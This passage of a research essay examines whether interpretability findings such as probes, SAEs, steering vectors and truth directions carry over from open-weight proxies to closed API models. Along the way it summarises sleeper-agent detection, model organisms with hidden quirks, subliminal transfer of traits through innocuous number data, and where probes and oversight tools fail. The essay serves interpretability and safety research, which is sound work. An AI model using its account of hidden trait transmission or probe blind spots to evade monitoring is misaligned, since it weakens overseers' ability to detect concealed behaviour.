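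The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the preference method needed pairs of answers and its training data therefore differed somewhat. The versions also behaved differently. On one set of attack prompts, 34% of attacks succeeded against the SFT version of Llama and 1% against the preference-trained version. Some of the internal differences may reflect this difference in behavior.

*SafeEvo* (2026) tracked Llama-3-8B through safety training. The refusal circuit changed gradually, and the similarity between the base model's circuit and those found several steps later was about 0.60. But the study also found more than one refusal circuit within the same checkpoint, so part of that difference could depend on which circuit the search found. Either way, the researcher has little reason to expect a circuit from her proxy's chat version to reappear part by part in her target.

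### Whether tools from the base model still work

Circuits can change while the information they use remains readable. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones in four base models: three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model. These were the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. Both the safe and unsafe test prompts contained alarming words; for example, "How can I kill a Python process?" counted as safe.

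The measure was AUC: of all the ways to pair an unsafe prompt with a safe one, the share in which the probe gives the unsafe prompt the higher score. It was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the descendants. Yet the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two groups of prompts form round clouds of equal size, a fixed probe should keep a share of their separation equal to

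cos θ

where θ is the angle of rotation. For the reasoning models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the angle alone is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work.

The probes did less well on prompts from another source. Their advantage in AUC over a classifier that saw only the text fell from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so part of the signal that carried over was whether a request sounded harmful. A truth probe needs the same check, because surviving post-training doesn't show that it detects truth.

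Tsatsos also cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that exposed one sleeper agent also exposed others with different hidden goals, but only if they had the same base model. The researcher's proxy and target almost certainly have different base models, so she can't count on a probe from the proxy working on the target. She can only count on being able to train a new one if she had access to the target's internals.

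SAEs trained on a base model also work fairly well on its chat version. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction became 7% to 8% worse, but about 5 points of that came from switching from web text to conversations, and only 2 to 3 from switching to the chat model. Transfer isn't guaranteed, though. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a base SAE worked almost perfectly on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on that of the first Gemma 2B.

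Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new situations, which they call feature drift. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 base-SAE features whose activity rose most on harmful requests. Only 5 of these were also among the 64 picked in the base model. Removing the combined direction of the chat model's 64 features from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the equivalent direction from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%.

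This is good causal evidence that old features contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that nothing new does. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the full refusal direction, so the old features accounted for about a quarter of it by squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could include something the base model lacked.

Steering vectors lose more of their effect when moved between models with different post-training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of vectors that improve a model's mathematics, added vectors trained on chat or maths versions to the corresponding base models. In the reported cases, these vectors gave 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base model got from vectors trained on it directly.

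*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops and revises its reasoning. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Both models had the representation, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack, much as copies A and B both represent truth but only A acts on it.

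### Which features are new

Researchers can also use crosscoders to find features that post-training added. Early crosscoders overcounted these features because their training penalised the length of each feature's vectors, which could shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the base model had the feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, and compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

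The features that remained specific to the chat model were easy to interpret. Several concerned different reasons for refusing, one was active when the user asked about the model's own experiences, and another when the user said something false. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

To test whether such features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model. Adding the top half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. But they couldn't tell a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different text, as it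 would after feature drift.

Given the false-statement feature, a truth direction that the researcher fits only in a chat model may partly consist of a feature for correcting users. A target with different post-training could lack that feature. Fitting the direction in the proxy's base model as well would show whether pretraining alone is enough to produce it.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

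How much post-training adds to a model also seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B base models on identical data, once with SFT and once with RL. Using crosscoders, they found that both the SFT and RL models shared most of their features with the base model. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT but only to 76.1 after RL.

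In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a vector to steer the base model towards each kind. The base model then wrote the answer. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

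For four models trained by RL, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on average across three sets of maths problems, with vectors added at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models that DeepSeek trained by SFT on R1's reasoning, it closed 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitating another model teaches it new ones.

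The conclusion about RL is the better supported of the two, because a successful reconstruction shows that the base model had most of what was needed, although the hybrid still relies on the reasoning model for its timing. New mechanisms are just one possible reason that a dozen or so vectors weren't enough in the failed reconstructions. The imitation models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did recover 15% to 20%, while the two smallest recovered essentially nothing. A separate crosscoder analysis, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, found that SFT for reasoning reuses features shared with the base model and suppresses some that only the base model has.

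RL may also change activations more at the scale closed developers use. Tsatsos left RL-only models out of the main comparison because the ones available for these bases had activations almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. A flagship model may have gone through far more RL, in environments that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The Model Organism Lottery

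When a closed model has a trait that no open model shows, researchers can train an open model to have it, creating what they call a model organism. However, the trait's internal form may depend on how the researchers trained it into the model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the post-training method matters. They trained 61 versions of two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model on chat transcripts that show the quirk, documents that describe it, or preference pairs. Another three did the same with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added the quirk during the developer's own preference-training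 stage, which was possible for OLMo because its training data is public.

For each quirk, the team tuned training so that the versions showed it about equally often, so any remaining difference between them was not mainly due to how strongly they showed the quirk. The team then tried to identify the quirk with the logit lens, a variant of it, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

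The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been part of the developer's own training stage. No ranking of the methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the source of the training data also changed the results, even with the same quirk and method. Shuffling the order of the data barely affected them, so the differences weren't just noise, though the team checked this for only one quirk.

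Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models, fine-tuning clean models of one family on transcripts from quirky or specially prompted models of the other. The oracles' accuracy was 16.3% for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. It fell to 5.6% when the teacher had been trained on preferences. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces of its unnatural training text, and that students lack these traces because their transcripts contain the quirk only in the teacher's normal style.

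Suppose the researcher's target lies in certain situations, and she fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on its false answers. As far as she knows, the two models have different base models. If her probe detects the fine-tuned model's lies, it may be picking up traces of the fine-tuning, and if it misses them, it might still detect the target's. She would do better to train several versions by different methods, match how often they lie, and keep only the findings that hold in all of them.

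Even this would leave out how the target came to lie. The study also used simple quirks and tiny models, so its percentages don't carry over to the target. Its best results came from comparing a trained model with the version it started from, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

### When one model learns from another's outputs

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into small reasoning models based on Qwen and Llama. Other cases are disputed. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of doing the same with Claude. Outsiders can't settle these claims by competitors. If the claim about Moonshot is true, Kimi K3 might seem a good proxy for Claude, for which Anthropic offers no open-weight alternative.

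But a model trained to write like another may not come to work like it internally. DeepSeek's distilled models reason in R1's style, yet Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests still worked on them when taken from the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. The distilled models had kept much of what they learned in pretraining, at least in how they represent harmful requests. The study didn't compare them with R1, so it can't rule out that R1 has a similar representation.

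In 2025 experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any mention of the trait and trained a student model on the numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trait transferred when teacher and student had the same base model, but not in the team's tests between independently initialised models.

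A simplified calculation shows why the base model matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ(T). On any given text, its outputs then change by about J · Δ(T), where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by

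Δ(S) = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ(T)

where η is the step size. Multiplying by the teacher's change gives

Δ(T) · Δ(S) = η · |J · Δ(T)|²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

A shared base helps a lot but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models, varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student came to favour the animal more than every control model did.

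| Teacher and student (Pythia, unless stated) | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column excludes runs that failed to beat the controls, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker. Some of what did transfer may not have been hidden in the weights. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies, students of the same Pythia model still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

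An open model distilled from a closed one will rarely share its base, so the researcher should expect it to learn mostly what the text shows and little of the internal state behind it. Agreement between the two is therefore misleading as evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models would agree on at least 90% of her test statements with probability 0.8 if they used the same mechanism and 0.2 if they didn't. Such agreement would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by 4. If one model had been trained to copy the other's answers, the 0.2 might become 0.7, and agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.14. Before she relies on agreement, she should find out as far as possible where the open model's post-training data came from.

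### What would transfer on each view

Post-training may mostly reuse what pretraining built, or it may also create new mechanisms. Both views compare a model with its own base model, so neither is enough to justify applying findings from an open-weight proxy to a closed target. That inference requires that the target's base model resemble the proxy's and that the target's post-training preserved the relevant mechanisms.

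| Finding in the proxy | If post-training mostly reuses | If it creates new mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is readable in the base model | Carries over if the two bases are alike | Probably still readable, but the verdict may depend on something else |
| Steering along the direction changes the chat model's verdict | Plausible, if both were trained to act on the same information | Carries over only with similar post-training |
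| A certain feature triggers refusal or lying | The feature may exist, but may respond to other situations | No basis for expecting it |
| Certain heads or layers do the work | No | No |

The experiments suggest that post-training reuses the base model's representations, since probes and SAEs usually still work afterwards and even reasoning models draw on features of their base. How a model uses those representations is less stable, and it changed with the training method in both Nguyen and colleagues' refusal circuits and the backtracking experiment. The researcher can therefore still claim that the target represents the information without knowing how it was post-trained, provided she finds the direction in base models too. Her claim that the target relies on that direction needs a condition about post-training that she can't currently check. Some developers have reported on emergent misalignment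 and introspection using the internals of their own models, and these cases may show how well such conditions hold.

She could measure the risk in the proxy using Qwen2.5-32B, which has several descendants with different training: a chat version, DeepSeek's distilled version, the RL-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and QwQ-32B, which had both SFT and RL. She could fit the truth direction once in the base model, apply it to all four, and then steer each of them. If the probe works in all four but steering changes the verdicts of only some, she will know which part of her claim depends on training that her target's developer hasn't disclosed.

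## Measuring agreement with the closed model through its API

The researcher has to test the closed model itself, through its API, to find out how closely an open model matches it. Steering the descendants of Qwen2.5-32B would show her how much post-training can change an open model, but would give her no information about the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, compares eleven models. It tests whether two models give the same answers with similar confidence, whether the same parts of the input are responsible, and whether signals inside one model predict what drives the other's answer.

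### What the log-odds reveal about the last layer

Because the softmax total cancels, the log-odds of TRUE over FALSE are a scaled projection of the model's final vector z on a single direction v, the difference between the two labels' learned vectors:

ℓ = z · v

The researcher can measure ℓ without knowing the target's architecture, as long as the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication. The layers before it can be dense, split into experts or repeated.

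Suppose she deletes a sentence from the prompt, and the final vector changes from z to z′. With Δz for z − z′, the log-odds change by

Δℓ = z · v − z′ · v = Δz · v = |Δz| · |v| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. This change is the sentence's attribution. Since |v| is fixed for a given model and pair of labels, the attribution depends on how far the deletion moves the state and how well the movement lines up with v. Take v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a deletion gives Δz = (4, −3), the state has moved a distance of 5, but at right angles to v, so the attribution is 0. If another gives Δz = (0.6, 0.8), the state has moved only a distance of 1, but exactly along v, and the attribution is 5. That could turn odds of 12 to 1 for TRUE into 12 to 1 against.

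A researcher can see only the product through the API, but she can measure both factors in an open model. The equation is exact for the vector after the model's final rescaling. A deletion usually also changes that rescaling, and in the open models the effect of that change was 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect. Chlenski and colleagues also added up nine variants of each label, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", which makes the projection approximate.

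### Four kinds of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues call the agreement between two models on a measurement "fidelity" and express it as r², the squared correlation. An r² of 1 means one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means they have no linear relation. This statistic is suitable because if a linear map A turned the proxy's final vectors into the target's and also matched up their readout directions, the target's log-odds would be a constant times the proxy's, and r² would be 1. A low r² therefore rules out such a map, though the two models could still share information in a looser way.

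Most of their results come from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. They split the prompts, including the instructions and questions, into 27,516 segments of roughly one sentence each, and deleted one segment at a time. They ran five models locally: four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. They called the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models.

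| Fidelity | What it compares | Access to the target | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Both models' log-odds | Log-probabilities | 0.718 |
| Attribution, by sentence | The change in both models' log-odds after the same deletion | Log-probabilities | 0.451 |
| Attribution, by word | The same, deleting single words | Log-probabilities | 0.168 |
| Mechanistic: attention | How much attention each model gives a segment, averaged over heads and layers | Weights | 0.904 |
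| Mechanistic: magnitude | \|Δz\| in both models | Weights | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic: alignment | cos θ in both models | Weights | 0.201 |
| Cross-level: attention | One model's attention with the other's attributions | Log-probabilities | 0.002 |
| Cross-level: magnitude | One model's \|Δz\| with the size of the other's attributions | Log-probabilities | 0.108 |

The models attend to the same segments almost identically, yet one model's attention is practically useless for predicting which segments push another model's answer towards TRUE or FALSE. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, because some of the signals that require the most access are the least informative about causes. Similar attention patterns in several open models are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

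The figure of 0.002 slightly understates how well attention predicts another model's attributions, because attributions can be positive or negative and attention is never negative. Mean attention explains 0.20 of the variation in the attributions' absolute values, or 0.14 on passage sentences alone.

Magnitude predicts attributions much better when only passage sentences are counted. Deleting an instruction changes every model's state a lot but hardly changes the answer, which makes the models look alike and magnitude look useless as a predictor. With the instructions and the question excluded, the models agree less on magnitude (0.599), but one model's magnitudes explain 0.425 of the size of another's attributions. In the abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference whose workshop published the study, Chlenski and colleagues listed magnitude among the weak predictors. Their revised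 results show that attention is a weak predictor but magnitude is not.

### How well open models predicted hosted ones

Over the 30 pairs of a local and a hosted model, median agreement was 0.669 for predictions, 0.404 for sentence attributions and 0.130 for word attributions. The sentence figure is close to the 0.399 for pairs of local models, so the hosted models were no harder to predict than another open model would be. But half of the 30 pairs involve the hosted Llama models, whose weights are public. The comparison also includes the tiny Qwen-0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model.

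An r² of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance and perfect agreement would give. To find the lower limit, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts where both models had given the same answers. This left an r² of 0.175 across all pairs, against an observed 0.451. Most of the 0.175 comes from the question, because deleting it moves both models away from their original answers. On passage sentences, the same shuffle left only 0.017, against an observed 0.404, so the passage-only r² is the better measure of whether two models use the same evidence. For local–hosted pairs, the observed passage-only r² is 0.365.

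Every model was run five times to estimate the upper limit on agreement between each pair. The open models reproduced their results exactly, but two runs of GPT-4o correlated at 0.953. The lowest limit for any pair was 0.913, so random variation in the hosted models explains almost none of the disagreement.

Agreement varied on other tests. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options fits a blank, median agreement over all pairs was only 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. A proxy that agrees with the target on one task may therefore not agree with it on another.

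In a further experiment, Chlenski and colleagues changed the system prompt instead of deleting text. They used an optimisation program to write ten new system prompts for a difficult reasoning test, then measured how each one shifted the models' log-odds. The shifts correlated weakly between models, with a mean r² of 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers themselves (0.84), but one model's response to a new prompt poorly predicted the other's (0.095).

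### Agreement that comes from getting the answers right

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 seems to show that models often give the same answer for different reasons. But part of it comes from the way the statistic works. In this invented example, two models judge six statements:

| Statement | Correct answer | Proxy's log-odds | Target's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | TRUE | 4 | 6 |
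| Cairo is in Egypt | TRUE | 5 | 3 |
| Lima is in Peru | TRUE | 6 | 6 |
| Oslo is in Chile | FALSE | −6 | −6 |
| Delhi is in Spain | FALSE | −5 | −3 |
| Accra is in Japan | FALSE | −4 | −6 |

The r² between the proxy's confidence and the target's is 0.90 across all six statements, but 0 among the three true statements and 0 among the three false ones. The high overall figure reflects only that both models' confidence differs between true and false statements. Once we know whether a statement is true, the proxy's confidence doesn't help us predict the target's.

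Attributions avoid most of this problem, because each one compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself, so the distance between the two groups cancels. For a fair comparison, one has to look at true and false answers separately, as Chlenski and colleagues did in their revised paper:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction | Attribution by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is True | 0.498 | 0.428 |
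| Correct answer is False | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each class the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses on prompts that both models get right. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal, because keeping only those prompts cuts off part of the range of the models' log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation. Chlenski and colleagues offer these rows only as a diagnostic. Still, the ICML abstract's claim that agreement on predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for transferring mechanistic findings now looks too strong, and the revised abstract drops "necessary". Models can agree fairly well on which sentences matter while differing in how confident they are.

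Still, even the better figures are far from 1. Pooled prediction fidelity also remains an efficient way to choose a proxy. Across the 55 pairs of models, its ranking of the pairs correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by attribution fidelity. A researcher can therefore measure the log-odds of several candidates first and run the sentence-deletion test only on the best two or three.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

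These averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked at individual prompts for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, the open model that best predicted GPT-4o. They calculated how much deleting each sentence of the passage weakened the answer Qwen had given, and called the largest of these values Qwen's "support" on that prompt. Support is high when Qwen's answer depends heavily on one sentence, and calculating it requires nothing from GPT-4o.

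On the third of prompts with the highest support, the most important sentence for Qwen was also the most important for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the remaining prompts. On the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's most important sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Much of the 82% agreement, but not all of it, can therefore be achieved without a model.

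The pattern held for the other hosted models. Qwen matched them 76% to 86% of the time on high-support prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B, used in Qwen's place, reached 70% to 84%. Pairs of hosted models matched each other 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support prompts, so an open proxy did about as well there as a second closed model would have.

Confidence is a much worse guide than support. When Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by the size of Qwen's log-odds, the top third had a slightly lower match than the rest. A model can assign high confidence to an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

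The method works mainly when the answer is True, because the passage usually states a True answer in one sentence. A False answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which no deletion can reveal. For prompts where Qwen answered False, the match was 53% to 68% with high support and 44% to 52% without it. This limits the method's use for studying lies, where the most important cases involve false statements.

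Removing input also doesn't show which circuit a model uses. Networks A and B, the two small adders that use their hidden units differently, would have an attribution fidelity of exactly 1, because they respond identically to every change in their inputs. A low score can be evidence that two models use different algorithms, but a high score can't establish that they use the same one.

The study covers only tasks with a short list of possible answers. Free text has no fixed pair of tokens whose probabilities one could compare. All eleven models were chat versions. The base versions of Qwen barely separated true from false answers at any size, so the results may depend on post-training as well as pretraining.

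### What an API hides

The researcher would need log-probabilities to repeat the study on a current flagship model. Claude and GPT-5 were left out of the comparison because their log-probabilities were not available. Some GPT-5 versions do return them, but unreliably. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that several versions returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. With only one alternative, she would know the probability of "true" but not of "false".

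The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which predates GPT-6.2 Astra, says that developers using the newer models must leave out requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so she can't measure log-odds on them. She could test Luna instead, but she would need a separate argument to apply a finding about Luna to Astra.

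Even an API that returns log-probabilities may omit some that are needed. The APIs in the study listed only the 19 most probable tokens, and when a model is nearly certain of one label, the other can drop off the list. Up to 9.4% of label scores were missing on BoolQ and up to 51% on ANLI, a test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Chlenski and colleagues left out the BoolQ segments with a missing label, so they lost the cases where the hosted models were most confident. Filling the gaps with an extreme value would have been worse, because it lowered the median attribution fidelity of local–hosted pairs from 0.404 to 0.165, mostly by creating huge spurious attributions.

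Hosted models also change. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs on one day, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier. Identical results on one day therefore don't guarantee that the model will be the same next month. Model names can also be ambiguous. For example, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, so researchers should always use the full name.

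The API sometimes answers with a different model from the one requested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.1 and several other models. If the developer has enabled an option called fallback, another Claude model then answers. The response names the model that produced it, but a script that saves only the text will lose this information. For about an hour, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute, without the usual marker in the response text.

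Ordinary interpretability work may trigger these classifiers. One category covers help with building competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Another covers requests to write out the model's internal reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section. A refusal arrives as a normal response, often with no text, so the researcher's program should record it separately from wrong answers.

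She should leave fallback off and start a new conversation for each prompt. Evaluation software can also turn fallback on. Inspect, a tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a setting for it. The Claude app is unsuitable for such tests because it switches models automatically, with a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation.

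### Working with text alone

Without log-probabilities, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If k of n replies are TRUE, her estimate of the log-odds is log(k / (n − k)), with a standard error of roughly

1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

where p is the true share. For a statement that the target calls true half the time, 100 replies give an error of about 0.2, which is good enough. For one with log-odds of 10, she would have to wait for about 22,000 replies to see a single FALSE. If deleting a sentence lowered the log-odds from 10 to 7, a set of 100 replies would usually contain no FALSE either before or after, and she would miss an attribution of 3. Repeated sampling therefore works only on statements about which the target is unsure.

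A reasoning model raises a further problem because it writes a chain of thought r before it answers. The share of TRUE replies is then an average over everything it might have written:

P(TRUE) = Σ P(r) · P(TRUE | r)

Each chain of thought leads to a different final vector, so the log-odds computed from the average probability across chains are no longer the projection of one internal state. A researcher can still use them to compare how two models behave, but can't relate them directly to the last layer. OpenAI's reasoning models also don't let her adjust the sampling temperature.

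Comparing mistakes is often more informative than comparing correct answers. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of true/false statements right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of statements and both be wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 94%, they must both be wrong on 7%, seven times the rate expected from independent errors. Shared errors could come from a similar mechanism, but also from misconceptions common on the web or from statements that are hard. To allow for this, the researcher should also calculate how often several unrelated open models are wrong on the same statements as the closed model, and check whether the rate for her proxy is clearly higher.

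In the BoolQ study, Qwen and a hosted model more often had the same most important sentence when both gave the same wrong answer. This happened in 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts, compared with 40% to 49% when Qwen was right and the hosted model was wrong. A proxy is therefore a poor guide to the target's errors unless it makes the same errors, which a researcher can check from the models' text answers alone.

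*Sightline* (2026) estimates whether data inserted into a prompt flowed into a model's output, using only the model's recorded prompts and outputs. Each of four models in turn stood in for the closed model, while each of the other three read its recorded calls. Across the twelve pairs, the results differed by −4.2 to +3.2 points from those obtained with the generating model's own internals. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the method was 14.3 to 15.5 points better than string matching.

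This result is encouraging for questions about where an output came from, but a reader that sees both the prompt and the output can work out much of that without computing the answer as the target did. The experimenters could also inspect the internals of the models they used, so the result isn't a test on a closed model.

Most other recent text-only tests address the more basic question of which model is answering. *KBF* (2026) is for customers who suspect that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. It identifies a model by the boundary of its knowledge and compares the reseller's service with the developer's own API. Across 16 services from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

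Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% share of substituted answers with a few hundred requests, without wrongly flagging any of the 26 ordinary honest services it tested. The method also requires scoring the answers on one's own hardware, presumably with a copy of the claimed model's weights, so it would be useful for checking a rented proxy but not a closed target.

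Changes in the surrounding prompt can cause false alarms in tests of this kind. For models that work as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tool a model chooses in a set of fixed situations. It reports that small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice but can alter the model's text enough for a text-based test to flag an honest provider. All these tests help the researcher make sure that her measurements come from the same target, but none of them is evidence of a shared mechanism.

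### Testing the truth direction against the target

Suppose the researcher has found a truth direction w in a proxy, and the target returns log-probabilities, as GPT-6 Luna does with reasoning switched off. She could proceed as follows.

1. **Pin down the target.** She writes down the full model name, the date and every setting, switches off search and other tools, and saves each complete response. On 50 trial statements, she checks how often both "true" and "false" appear among the listed tokens.

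2. **Write two sets of statements.** The first consists of plain facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France." These have no evidence to delete, so she also writes short passages about invented cities, each followed by a statement to judge. For every false statement, one sentence of the passage should contradict it outright, which avoids the difficulty with False answers on BoolQ. In some passages, the decisive sentence should share few words with the statement. The two sets test different things, because a model could represent facts about the world and consistency with a passage along different directions.

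3. **Compare the log-odds.** She calculates r² separately for true and false statements, and includes enough difficult ones for confidence to vary. If the two models barely agree on either set, she should try another proxy.

4. **Delete the passage sentences one at a time.** She compares the attributions of the two models, again within each class. For the lower limit, she shuffles the attributions among sentences with the same position and the same answers. For the upper limit, she runs the target five times.

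5. **Bring in the truth direction.** For each deletion, she measures how far the proxy's activation h moves along w at the layer where she found the direction: w · (h − h′). She then checks how well these shifts predict the target's attributions, and repeats this with random directions of the same length. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test steering vectors or probes in this way, but they suggest extending their method to such signals.

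6. **Separate truth from agreement with the user.** In part of the prompts, a user states a belief that contradicts the passage. If w follows the passage while the target's answer follows the user, the target may still represent the truth, but it isn't basing its answer on it.

7. **Check for drift.** On the last day, she repeats 100 of the first day's prompts. If the results differ by more than the five repeated runs did, the developer has probably changed something, and she should analyse the two periods separately.

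Suppose that shifts along the truth direction w explain 35% of the variation in the target's attributions, random directions explain 10%, and the proxy's own attributions explain 36% (these figures are invented). Then w would predict the target's responses almost as well as the proxy's entire output does. That would support her claim that both models respond to the same evidence about truth, but the target might still encode that information in several directions or along a curve. If w did no better than the random directions, she would have no evidence that it is related to the target's answers, even if it worked well as a probe in the proxy.

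## Comparing with what developers report from inside their own models

Outsiders can't examine a closed model's internals through an API, even when its outputs closely agree with their predictions. Developers can examine them, and sometimes publish what they find. If outsiders then look for the same thing in open-weight models, comparing the two results shows whether an inference from the open models to the closed one would have been right. Few such pairs of results exist, and in some the open experiment only loosely resembles the closed one.

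### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose results Anthropic first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations at one layer while it replied.

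A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. If the order didn't matter, a model could mention bread first and then infer the injection from its own words.

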